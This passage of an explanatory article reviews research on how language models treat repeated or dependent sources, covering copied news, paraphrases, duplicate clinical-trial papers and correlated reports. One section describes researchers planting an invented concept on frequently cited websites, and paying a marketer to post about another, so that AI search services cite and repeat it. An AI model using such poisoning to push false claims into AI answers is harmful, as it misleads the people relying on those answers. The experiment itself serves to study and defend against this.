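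The effect was 70 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 55 for Claude Opus 4.7, 27 for Kimi-K2.6 and 18 for Grok 4.3. For GPT-6 Sol, the newest OpenAI model in the test, it was less than one point. GPT-6 Sol followed the sources' past records, and all of its choices reversed when Zhang and colleagues swapped those records. The result shows that a newer model doesn't necessarily give more weight to independence. It doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol would accept a claim repeated in three reprints, because the disputed scenarios had no single correct answer and the model followed the records so closely that independence may have had little chance to change its choices.

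Small models also respond differently to repetition. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) presented four models with repeated claims in a simulated news feed. Gemma 3 4B rated repeated claims as truer, while GPT-5 nano was mildly sceptical of them. Developers of retrieval agents should therefore test the model they plan to use.

### Showing the judge one report per chain

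Since two of the judges ignored the note about shared sources, Metales and colleagues tried changing the evidence instead. Their filter works in three steps:

1. It compares the wording of each new article with earlier ones and adds near-copies to the same chain.
2. If the wording differs, it extracts the names, dates, numbers and quotations from both articles and calculates how many are new. If the result is below 0.4, it adds the later article to the earlier one's chain.
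3. It shows the judge only the earliest report from each chain, up to ten reports in all, and asks for a new verdict whenever this evidence changes.

The calculation in the second step is

novelty = (items in the later article that are missing from the earlier one) / (all items in the later article).

Suppose an article about the Prague affair contains ten such items, eight of which are already in the original report. Its novelty is 2/10, or 0.2, so the filter treats it as a copy. The idea is that a rewrite changes the words but keeps the names and figures, while a reporter who investigates independently usually finds new ones.

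This step is needed because comparing the wording catches 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced. The novelty test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, which had a median novelty of 0.21. When phi4 also had to invent a few details to make the copy look like original reporting, the test caught 74%. The names and figures accounted for the test's results, and including quotations didn't improve them.

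The researchers then inserted a true or false claim into each of 15,084 real news articles and ran the filter on them. Most false claims appeared in an original article and ten copies or rewrites of it. In the collusion test, each false claim appeared in two separate articles. The table shows the share of claims each judge accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
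|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in copied articles | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in rewritten articles | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The result for copied articles is partly circular, because the researchers took those articles from chains that the same wording comparison had found. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. The judges also had a simpler task than someone reading the news, since they saw only the inserted sentence and the outlet's name.

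With the filter, phi4 accepted about 2 percentage points fewer true claims and Llama 3.2 about 10 fewer. Repetition had made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept both true and false claims, so removing it led the model to reject more of both. A filter also can't help a judge that accepts a claim after reading one report. In an earlier simulation, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 65% of copied lies when given one report per chain, compared with 75% when given all the reports.

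Counting chains without a judge worked worse. A rule that accepted any claim with two chains accepted 99% of the lies from colluding outlets but only half of the true claims, because the other half had only one source. The filter also keeps or drops each report as a whole, but *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) points out that a partly dependent report can still add a little evidence.

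### What the filter misses

Journalists who work from a wire story or a press release often add a local name, a figure or some background. To test how the filter handles such additions, the researchers labelled 250 pairs of articles about the same events without looking at the filter's scores. They agreed that 100 pairs were independent and that 63 came from the same source. The filter wrongly merged one of the 100 independent pairs but recognised only 11 of the 63 same-source pairs, or 17%.

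A different threshold wouldn't solve this. The median novelty was 0.57 for the dependent articles and 0.68 for the independent ones, so the two groups overlap heavily. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 would catch 30% of the dependent articles and wrongly merge 5% of the independent ones. Comparing the wording separates the groups better, because some journalists keep long passages of the original.

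Another problem, which better thresholds can't fix, is that the filter compares whole articles rather than claims. In the Prague example, the reporter who found the taxi driver adds the driver's name, the fare and the time of the ride. If half of the items in that article are new, its novelty is 0.5, and the filter counts it as a separate source even for the claim about the payment, which the reporter copied. An agent would have to trace that claim separately.

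One missed copy can undo much of the filter's benefit. If the filter misses each rewrite independently with a probability of 9%, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.91^10, or 61%, and the judge then receives what appear to be two sources. The real figure may be lower because the filter tends to miss several rewrites of the same article or none. When the researchers generated ten rewrites of each of 20 articles, the filter missed at least one rewrite for only 15% of the articles.

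The filter misses colluding outlets entirely, because it can only measure whether two articles resemble each other and each outlet writes its own. To detect the collusion, an agent would have to check how each outlet got its information, who owns the outlets, and when they published.

### Paraphrases and separate documents

In these experiments the judges knew nothing about the people involved. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested whether repetition can also overturn an answer a model already prefers. The test set, GroupQA, has 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 passages from web pages, about nine per question and split almost evenly between the two sides.

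Naphade recorded how four models answered 200 randomly chosen questions without any documents, then gave each model up to ten passages that all supported the opposite answer. The passages either came from different web pages or were paraphrases of a single passage. Passages from different pages reversed 63% to 68% of the answers, while paraphrases reversed 70% to 77%. The difference was largest, at 64% for different pages and 76% for paraphrases, in a model the results label only "FL", which is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or a similar small Gemini model.

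For Llama 3.1 70B, one or two separate passages changed more answers than one or two paraphrases did, but paraphrases changed more as their number grew. A careful reader would give a fifth separate document more weight than a fifth paraphrase, because only the separate document might add evidence. The comparison isn't perfect, because Naphade didn't trace the separate web pages to their origins, so some of them may also have shared a source.

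Further passages changed fewer answers when the model had first seen one passage on each side. For Llama 3.1 70B, the separate passages now had more influence than the paraphrases, though in smaller models the paraphrases sometimes still had more. Agents therefore have reason to search for evidence against a claim even when they have found plenty in favour.

Asking the model which passage most affected its answer is not a reliable check. Llama 3.1 70B identified the passage whose removal would most change its answer for only 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing among nine passages.

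Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repeating information from a less credible source can reverse a model's preference for a more credible one. Their method of changing the model reduced this bias toward repeated information by up to 79%.

Repetition matters much less when nothing contradicts the answer and the model only has to find it. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) asked small models about fictional events and gave them up to five documents that all supported the right answer. Extra copies and paraphrases produced no significant improvement, while documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post, improved correctness by 17% to 47%. Varied documents can therefore help an agent understand a fact even if they don't confirm it.

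### Many paths to one study

Some agents search a graph, a network of linked items such as studies, results, tables and claims. A single experiment can appear there as a result, a table entry and a conclusion, and an agent that reaches all three might count them as three pieces of evidence. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with graphs built around 800 fictional claims. It compared five paths leading back to one study with five paths leading back to five studies, with the evidence worded the same way in both. The table shows the probability each model gave the claims, averaged over 200 of them.

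| Model | One study, one path | One study, five paths | Five studies, five paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Extra paths to the same study should not change the probability a model gives, while extra studies should raise it. Qwen3-4B's probability rose 7.5 points with the extra paths and only 0.4 with the four extra studies. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 mini gave higher probabilities with the extra studies and slightly lower ones when one study had five paths. But Qwen3-8B counted five sources when there was one, so a model's stated count of its sources may not match how it weighs them.

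The models then explored the graphs themselves, with six moves each. One arrangement had one study for the claim and one against, so the correct verdict was "mixed". When five paths led to the supporting study instead of one, the share of moves spent returning to studies already seen rose by 6 to 39 percentage points across all four models. Accuracy fell by 11 points for Qwen3-4B and 62 for GPT-5 mini, but rose for the other two.

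GPT-5 mini's accuracy probably dropped because it missed evidence rather than because it counted one study five times. The share of available studies it reached fell by 31 points. There were only two studies, so the share of runs in which it missed one rose by about 62 points, which almost exactly matches the loss of accuracy. Redundant paths can therefore mislead an agent by using up its search before it reaches evidence for the other side.

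As with the news copies, changing the evidence worked better than explaining it. Across four arrangements of the graph, Qwen3-4B was right 43% of the time with or without source labels, and 42% with both labels and instructions to count distinct sources. When Wang and colleagues grouped all the paths from one study into a single option, accuracy rose to 83%. Grouping also made the graphs much simpler to explore, which may explain part of the gain. On 188 real scientific claims, where each graph contained only one document, grouping reduced accuracy by about 17 points compared with showing the labels. Training the agent to avoid repeats also made it leave more studies unread.

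### A made-up concept in AI search

In these experiments, researchers planted the false claims that reached the models. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary web posts could get invented information into ten public AI search services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google AI and ByteDance's Doubao.

They invented the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced a problem in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%, and credited the figure to a nonexistent institute. In April 2026 they published one article about it on each of nine websites that the search services often cited, such as Medium, YouTube and the Chinese site Zhihu. They did the same for an opinion topic and an invented product, then questioned the services every day for a week.

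| Topic | Services that cited the posts | Answers that cited them | Answers that repeated an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cactus Gravity Protocol | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| An invented split keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The percentages cover only answers given from the day a service first cited one of the posts on a topic, and they leave out services that never did. Over the full week and all the topics, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the posts.

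The opinion topic may have done poorly because the web already had plenty of material about it. That can't explain the keyboard's result, since nobody had written about the keyboard before either. The three topics differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

A service can also cite a source without presenting its claim as true. Perplexity cited the posts about the protocol in 37% of its answers but never repeated their invented details. Liu and colleagues recorded whether those details appeared in an answer, but not whether the answer endorsed them.

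They repeated the experiment with ten more inventions, including a snack shop, a theme park and a television show, and published three posts about each. For nine of the ten, between three and eight services cited the posts. No service cited the posts about the tenth, a scented storage box, apparently because the services misread its name and searched for something else. DeepSeek cited none of the posts on any of the 13 topics, although it had cited 970 web pages when the researchers asked it ordinary questions the month before.

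The choice of site seemed to matter more than the number of posts. In a comparison using little-known travel destinations, one article on a frequently cited website was enough for at least one service to pick it up. On rarely cited sites, the best result took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citation within a week. Doubao was still citing the protocol four days after the researchers deleted the articles.

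One author wrote all nine articles about the protocol, and none was based on an observation, so they had no evidence root. A retrieval agent that counted websites would have found nine sources. It could have noticed that none of them could be traced to an experiment, and that nobody had mentioned the protocol before that week.

Timing can also reveal a paid campaign. The researchers paid a marketing company $14 to promote another invented topic, a medical-sounding imaging method. The company published 13 posts on five websites within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented terms.

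## Two papers from one clinical trial: recognising dependence without using it

Two papers can share an evidence root even if neither copies a word of the other. Researchers who run a clinical trial often publish several papers about it, each with its own title, figures and findings. These papers describe the same patients, so together they provide evidence from only one experiment on whether the drug works. A filter that looks for copied wording could easily miss this connection.

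### Why reviewers count studies

Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2013) explain in *Reporting characteristics of non-primary publications of results of randomized trials* that the first paper on a trial usually gives the main result, with data from every hospital that took part. Later papers may cover a subgroup of patients, side effects or a longer follow-up. By January 2022, *regCOVID*, a project that matches registered COVID-19 studies to publications, had found at least one linked article for 565 treatment trials. About 35% of these trials had more than one article, and 19% had three or more, although some of the linked articles were reviews or editorials.

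Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, requires reviewers to link all reports of the same study and count the study once. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, gives this rule and says that reviewers should still keep the later reports, which may contain useful information about how the researchers ran the trial.

Linking reports can take what the chapter calls "detective work". The best clues include the trial's registration number, sponsor, hospitals, dose, dates and number of patients. Many papers omit the registration number, which is the most convenient clue. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined the published results of 750 trials and found the number in only 37% of the abstracts and 45% of the full papers.

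Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, measured what happens when reviewers miss the links. They studied ondansetron, a drug that prevents vomiting after surgery, and found that nine trials appeared in 23 reports, none of which clearly referred to the others. Counting each trial once, they calculated that 6.4 patients must take a common dose to prevent one from vomiting. Including the duplicates lowered that figure to 4.9, so the drug seemed to help about 20 patients in every hundred instead of 16.

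Double counting changed the estimate here because researchers had republished the trials with the best results. The three duplicated trials of this dose gave a figure of 3.9, compared with 9.5 for the other sixteen. Counting a typical trial twice would have made the estimate look more precise without changing it much.

### Three papers on a migraine drug

In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models follow the same rule. One example is the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency, compared with a placebo, in adults with episodic migraine.

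The initial evidence came from *A Controlled Trial of Erenumab for Episodic Migraine* (2017), the main report of the STRIVE trial. The trial included 955 patients who had about eight migraine days a month. Monthly erenumab injections reduced this by 3.2 days at the lower dose and 3.7 at the higher one, compared with 1.8 days for the placebo.

Diener, Ashina and colleagues (2021), in *Erenumab prevents the occurrence of migraine attacks and not just migraine days*, later analysed the same 955 patients to see whether the drug prevented attacks or shortened them. They found that it mainly prevented them. This was a new finding, but it came from the same evidence root. (Another paper, *Efficacy and safety of erenumab in women*, looked at 232 women from STRIVE with a history of menstrual migraine.)

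The independent evidence came from *ARISE*, in which Dodick, Ashina and colleagues (2018) gave 577 other adults the lower dose or a placebo. Monthly migraine days fell by 2.9 with the drug and 1.8 with the placebo.

Messoud Ashina is an author of both the later STRIVE paper and the ARISE report, so an agent that linked papers by shared authors could wrongly merge the two trials. It could also miss real duplicates, since four of the pairs that Tramèr and colleagues found had no author in common. The registration number is a better guide here because both STRIVE papers have the same one and ARISE has a different one.

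### Right in one task, wrong in the other

Krishna and colleagues gave the models two tasks. In the recognition task, a model saw the main STRIVE report and two further papers and had to say which one added independent evidence. It did this five times for each order of the two further papers. In the aggregation task, it saw the main report and just one of the further papers, judged how well the evidence supported the claim, and marked whether the new paper provided "independent corroboration". Each call was separate, so the model never saw its earlier answers.

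GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, picked ARISE in all ten recognition calls, but it marked the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all five aggregation calls. The table gives the results for the migraine example and two similar ones. Each cell gives the number of correct recognition calls, followed by the number of aggregation calls that over-credited the paper from the same trial.

| Model | Migraine | Asthma | Kidney disease |
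|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10/10, 5/5 | 10/10, 5/5 | 10/10, 5/5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10/10, 5/5 | 10/10, none valid | 10/10, 5/5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5/10, 5/5 | 5/10, none valid | 5/10, none valid |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5/10, none valid | 5/10, none valid | 5/10, 5/5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 10/10, 5/5 | 5/5, none valid | 5/5, 5/5 |

All 45 valid aggregation answers made the mistake, but only the models that scored 10/10 for recognition clearly showed that they could recognise dependence. Gemma and Llama scored 5/10, which a model would get by always choosing the paper in the same position.

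GPT-5.5 correctly reported a duplicate or no change in all 45 calls where the added paper was an exact repeat or there was no added paper, so it was not marking everything as corroboration. But it missed repetition when the added paper had a new title and a new analysis.

The two tasks also had different instructions, which makes the contrast harder to interpret. The researchers explained in the recognition instructions that a follow-up or subgroup analysis of the same study is not independent, but they did not define independence in the main aggregation instructions. GPT-5.5 may have taken "independent corroboration" to mean support from another paper. This explanation fits the kidney example, where GPT-5.5 stopped making the mistake once the researchers stated the general rule. Qwen3-4B kept making it even when they told it that the papers came from the same trial.

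So GPT-5.5 could apply the distinction, but did so only when told to. That still matters for a retrieval agent, because a user who asks whether a drug works will rarely define independence.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the mistake would change an answer. Krishna and colleagues used the count of "independent corroboration" marks as their main measure, rather than the models' support scores, because a later analysis can legitimately add something. An agent that wrongly marks the paper as independent corroboration might barely change its confidence, or might become much too confident.

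### An independent study also has to fit the claim

A new trial can be entirely independent and still not corroborate a claim. Krishna and colleagues write S(E₀) for the set of studies behind the existing evidence and s(u) for the study behind a new paper u. The paper adds a study only if

s(u) ∉ S(E₀),

meaning that its study is not already in the set. It corroborates the claim only if, in addition, its result agrees with the claim and concerns the same kind of patients, treatment, comparison, outcome and period.

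ARISE meets these conditions for the claim that erenumab reduces migraine frequency. It would not corroborate the claim that the higher dose works, because it tested only the lower one. It also would not corroborate the claim that the benefit lasts six months, because it measured the results in the third month. Its main results don't show whether the drug shortens attacks.

In another example, the claim was that olaparib delays the return of ovarian cancer when patients take it after their first round of chemotherapy. The added trial had good results, but its patients had already relapsed. A reader who checks only whether the trial is new and positive would count it as support, although the drug might work at one stage of the disease and not the other.

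An independent result can also count against a claim. One set of evidence began with a trial in which older people who took vitamin D and calcium had fewer falls. In the added trial, a large yearly dose of vitamin D led to more falls. An agent that counts independent studies on vitamin D and falls would find two, but they don't support each other.

GPT-5.5 ignored positive results from the wrong patients or treatments in all 15 calls, and it registered conflicting results in all 15. Its trouble with papers from the same trial was therefore not a general inability to judge medical evidence.

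Independent trials can still share weaknesses. The drug company Amgen funded ARISE and helped to fund STRIVE, so the same commercial interest could have affected both. This is a reason to give the second trial somewhat less weight than one run by a group with no stake in the result, but the second trial is still much better evidence than another analysis of the first 955 patients.

### Grouping papers by trial

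Krishna and colleagues then tried a remedy on two more examples, one about HIV treatment and the other about lung cancer. They labelled each paper with its trial and told the models to group papers by trial before judging. They also told the models that several reports of one trial could add detail but did not count as independent studies.

With grouping, GPT-5.5 no longer over-credited the same-trial paper in any call, down from four of five calls in each example. It still credited the independent trial in every call, so it hadn't merely become more reluctant to credit anything.

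Grouping had mixed effects on the small models. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B over-credited the same-trial paper every time, with or without grouping. Grouping took Ministral 3 8B from five mistakes to none on lung cancer, but the model gave no valid answers about the same-trial paper on HIV. Llama 3.1 8B made no mistakes on HIV even without grouping, and its grouped answers on lung cancer were invalid.

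The researchers supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could work out the groups from ordinary search results. That may be the harder task, because most abstracts don't include registration numbers.

The evidence is also thin. The study had 14 sets of claims and papers, which the researchers chose as clear test cases, and only five isolated the question of whether two papers came from one trial. Repeating a call five times shows whether a model is consistent but adds no medical examples. It shows even less for the small models, because they were set to always select the most probable next word.

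Many answers were also rejected because they broke the strict format or did not copy their quotations exactly. All 550 of GPT-5.5's answers passed, but each of the other models had between 70 and 155 rejected. The comparison leaves out the rejected answers, and a model may have done better or worse on them than on the answers that passed.

### Identifying a difference and acting on it

Zhang and colleagues' experiment on 13 models has a much larger sample. Its 500 invented scenarios concern everyday facts, such as which cabinet holds a binder. The researchers asked each model to identify a difference between sources and, in a separate call, to decide which answer had better support. They then changed only that difference and measured how many decisions changed with it.

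In one pair of scenarios, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight, and the researchers then swapped these records. GPT-5.4 always identified the source with the better record, but swapping the records changed its choices by only 6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the better source 99% of the time, and its choices changed by 33 points. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better source, and its choices changed by 100 points. The sources differed only in their records, so it is hard to defend a model that identifies the better source but doesn't use that information when choosing between them.

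The next table concerns independence. "Origins identified" is how often a model correctly matched messages to the original records behind them and judged how complete those records were. The other columns show how much its choices changed, in percentage points, with a negative number for a change in the opposite direction.

| Model | Origins identified | Separate instead of shared evidence | Same speaker repeats a report | Second speaker passes on the same record | Second speaker has a separate record |
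|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 70.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% | 55.0 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 99% | 18.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 8.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0.4 | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 0.7 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

All six models could correctly identify where the messages came from almost every time, but the effect of independence in the main comparison ranged from less than one point to 70 points.

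The columns for repeated and passed-on reports are easier to judge than the others, because neither kind of report adds an observation, so the right change is zero. GPT-5.4 comes close to zero. For Claude Opus 4.7, the two changes add up to 27 points, the same as its change for a separate record. GPT-6 Sol became less likely to accept a report when the same speaker repeated it, which is also a mistake.

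### Why a small effect can be reasonable

A sensible reader could produce the same 0.7 points as GPT-6 Sol in the main comparison, even though the result looks like a failure to use independence. In those scenarios the two sources had equally good records, with both right seven times in eight or both right four times in eight. Suppose two such sources say that the binder is in the lower of two cabinets, and we start from even odds.

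If each source is right seven times in eight, its report has a likelihood ratio of (7/8)/(1/8), or 7. When both sources rely on one observation, the probability that the lower cabinet is correct is 7/8, or 88%. When they made separate observations with independent errors, the odds are 49 to 1, a probability of 98%. The reader should choose the lower cabinet in both cases but be more confident in the second.

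If the sources are right only half the time, the likelihood ratio is 1. A report should then not change the reader's confidence, and neither should a second, independent one.

GPT-6 Sol's choices fit this account. They changed by 94 points when both sources' records improved from four in eight to seven in eight, which left little room for independence to affect them. With a different arrangement of reports, replacing a shared record with a separate one changed the model's choices by 42 points (last column of the table), so it does use independence in some situations.

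A large effect isn't necessarily right either. Zhang and colleagues didn't define a correct answer for these choices, and recorded only which answer a model chose, not its confidence. A model whose confidence in an answer rose from 49% to 51% would count as having changed its answer, while one whose confidence rose from 88% to 98% would not.

### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could change what three Qwen models relied on. They added one of four things to the scenario before the question: irrelevant text, a prose summary of the relevant facts, the same facts in a structured record, or that record with a rule for weighing evidence. The rule was to consider each source's past accuracy, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events happened. It also stated that repeated reports of the same evidence are not independent corroboration.

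Restating the facts made past records influence the two larger models more. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 point to 26, and adding the rule to the structured record raised it to 64. For Qwen3.6-27B, the effect rose from 5 points to 14 and then to 65. Both models could already identify the better source, so the additions changed how they used the information. For Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout.

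The effect on independence was different. The table shows by how many points the models' choices changed when the second speaker had a separate record instead of the same one as the first.

| Addition to the scenario | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 59.4 | 28.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 30.0 | 65.6 | 42.6 |
| Facts in prose | 14.4 | 44.8 | 14.8 |
| Facts in a structured record | 36.2 | 54.2 | 25.4 |
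| Structured record and rule | 58.2 | 73.4 | 44.8 |

The prose summary made all three models less sensitive to independence, even though it stated which reports shared a record. This may be because it also drew attention to other facts, such as past accuracy and timing, which then competed with independence.

Adding the rule to the structured record raised the effect by about 20 points in every model. But in the two larger models, irrelevant text of similar length, used as a control, also raised the effect. The rule raised it by only 8 points more than that text did in Qwen3.5-27B, and by 2 points more in Qwen3.6-27B.

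Restating the facts also had a side effect in Qwen3.5-27B. With nothing added, repeating a report moved the model's choices 1 point towards the reported answer. Repetition moved them away from that answer by 26 points with the prose summary, 12 points with the structured record, and 17 points with the record and rule. The model seems to have treated repetition as a reason for distrust, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the note on copied news. All three models still answered correctly every time when a trusted record settled the question, so a test of plain accuracy would not have detected these changes.

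### Testing what an agent does with dependence

An agent that correctly says whether two sources are independent can make the distinction when asked. To find out whether it also uses the distinction, a developer has to change the sources and see whether the agent's answer changes.

With the migraine papers, the agent would estimate the probability that erenumab reduces migraine frequency from the main STRIVE report alone, then with the later STRIVE paper added, and then with ARISE added instead. If the estimates were 80%, 90% and 90%, the agent would have given another analysis of the same patients as much weight as a new trial, whatever it said about their independence. Estimates of 80%, 81% and 90% would be much better. The later STRIVE paper may justify a small increase because it shows that the result holds for the number of attacks as well as the number of migraine days.

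The developer should ask for probabilities, since a plain "yes" could hide the difference. The prompts should leave out any reminder about independence that real users wouldn't give, and some of the papers should lack registration numbers. Including new trials that deserve credit is just as important, because otherwise an agent that never counted a second paper would pass.

One remedy is to have the agent group its sources by origin and then give it those groups when it writes the answer. Krishna and colleagues did not test this, but their results for GPT-5.5 make it promising, because that model sorted the papers correctly and used groups supplied by someone else. Qwen3-4B also sorted most of the papers correctly but ignored the groups, so a developer would need to check the final answers as well as the grouping.

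## How much a partly dependent source should count

Grouping papers by trial stops an agent from counting one trial several times, but it doesn't determine how much a second paper from the same trial should add. Many sources are only partly independent, like the two guests who watched the same handover across a dim lobby.

### A formula for correlated sources

Suppose three people estimate the size of a crowd from one photograph. The camera angle misleads all three by making the crowd look larger than it was, and each person also makes their own counting mistakes. Averaging the three estimates reduces the error from counting mistakes but not the error from the camera angle.

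Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If any two of k sources have errors with correlation r, together they are worth

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent sources. With r = 0 they are worth k, and with r = 1 they are worth one. For three sources with a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.6) = 3/2.2, or about 1.4.

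The crowd estimates show where this comes from. Variance measures how widely errors spread. Suppose the photograph contributes a variance of 60 to each estimate and the person's own counting contributes 40. The shared part is then 60% of the total, so r is 0.6. The average of three estimates has a variance of 60 + 40/3, or about 73.3, because averaging partly cancels the counting errors but not the error from the photograph. This makes the three estimates equivalent to 100/73.3, or about 1.4, independent ones. Adding more people hardly helps, since ten estimates would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and no number of estimates could be equivalent to more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

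The formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, that all the sources are equally accurate, and that every pair has the same correlation. The last assumption often fails. If two of three reports are identical and the third is independent, the three count as exactly two independent reports. But the average correlation between pairs is one third, so the formula gives 1.8.

For a yes-or-no question, an agent can use n as a rough exponent. If each report has a likelihood ratio of L, then

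odds after the evidence = odds before × Lⁿ.

Three strangers say they saw the Prague payment, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Together, the reports raise the payment's probability from 5% to 59% if the strangers' errors are independent, and to 14% if two of them are only repeating the third. If they all watched from the same dark corner and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the combined likelihood ratio is 3^1.36, or about 4.5, and the probability is 19%. An agent wouldn't know the exact correlation, but it could try several plausible values and see whether its answer changes.

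Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested what happens when someone ignores the correlation. A small language model read memos about 300 fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue. A typical memo was off by about 50 on a revenue of about 500, and the model added its own errors. From one or more estimates per company, Bara calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo treated as independent.

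Allowing for the shared memo kept the figure between 85% and 94%. When 16 estimates each came from a different memo, both methods reached 93%, so the number of reports wasn't the problem.

The correction still fell short of 95% because the model tended to misread a memo the same way each time. The correlation between its reading errors was 0.72. If only the memo's own error were shared, r would be 0.33 and the 32 estimates would be worth almost three independent ones. The shared misreadings raise r to about 0.81, so the 32 estimates are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Running the same model over the same page many times therefore adds very little information.

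### The exact worth of three agreeing reports

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* replaces the bell curve with yes-or-no reports, for which the right answer can be calculated exactly. In each of 2,976 invented cases, a hidden state is either 1 or 0. Each of two sources takes its own reading of the state and issues three reports, some of which may reverse that reading. Any single report is right 65% of the time, however dependent the reports are.

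The researchers varied the correlation between the accuracy of one report and that of another from the same source. At a correlation of 0, the source's reading is always right and each report has a separate 35% chance of reversing it. At 1, the reading is right 65% of the time and all three reports repeat it exactly. At 0.6, the reading is right 69% of the time and each report has a 10% chance of reversing it.

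In this last case, the probability that all three reports are "1" is 0.50 if the state is 1 and 0.23 if it is 0, so the likelihood ratio is 2.2. A single report has a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Since 1.86^1.27 is about 2.2, the three agreeing reports count as much as 1.27 independent ones. The last column of the table shows the probability that the state is 1 after those three reports, starting from 50%.

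| Correlation within a source | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | Worth by the formula | Probability after the three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 65% |

The formula overestimates slightly at the middle levels, but it is much more accurate than counting the three reports as three or as one. Most of the extra value comes from the second report. At a correlation of 0.3, the second report adds 0.53 of an independent report and the third adds 0.18.

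### When "count each source once" makes answers worse

The researchers gave the models all the details of how the reports arose, including the correlation, and asked for the probability that the state was 1. They asked again with an added instruction to use only the earliest report from each source.

This rule is right when the reports are exact repeats, but it throws away four of the six reports even when they err independently. In that case, if all six reports say "1" and the starting probability is 50%, the correct probability is 98%, but the rule gives 78%. The rule can also keep the wrong report, because the earliest may be the one that disagrees with the source's other two.

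The next table compares three rules by their average squared distance from the exact probability. An error of 0.04 corresponds to a typical miss of about 20 percentage points.

| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all six reports as independent | 0 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority once | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |

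Taking the majority also gives each source one vote, but it does better than taking the earliest report because it uses all three reports. It still undervalues a source whose reports all agree, unless those reports are copies.

The models responded to the instruction in quite different ways. These are the results for the 744 cases in which the reports erred independently:

| Model | Error without the instruction | Error with it | Answers that matched the rule |
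|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 744 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 | 0.044 | 744 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 727 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.079 | 0.065 | 165 |

Opus and Sol gave almost exactly the right answers at first. They then followed the instruction perfectly, so their answers became as inaccurate as the rule.

Without the instruction, Luna often just repeated the starting probability, as if it had seen no reports. The instruction brought its answers closer to the right ones on average, although Luna rarely followed it. All but one of the 165 answers that matched the rule's came from cases where the rule itself gave the starting probability, so those matches don't show that Luna applied the rule.

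The instruction to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were copies, cutting its error from 0.031 to 0.001. Without it, Haiku treated three identical reports from one source as worth 2.9 independent ones. Opus and Sol gained nothing because they were already right.

Opus and Sol followed the instruction best and Luna worst, but the instruction improved Luna's answers to the independent reports the most. A developer therefore needs to compare answers with and without the instruction on questions with known answers, not only check whether models follow it.

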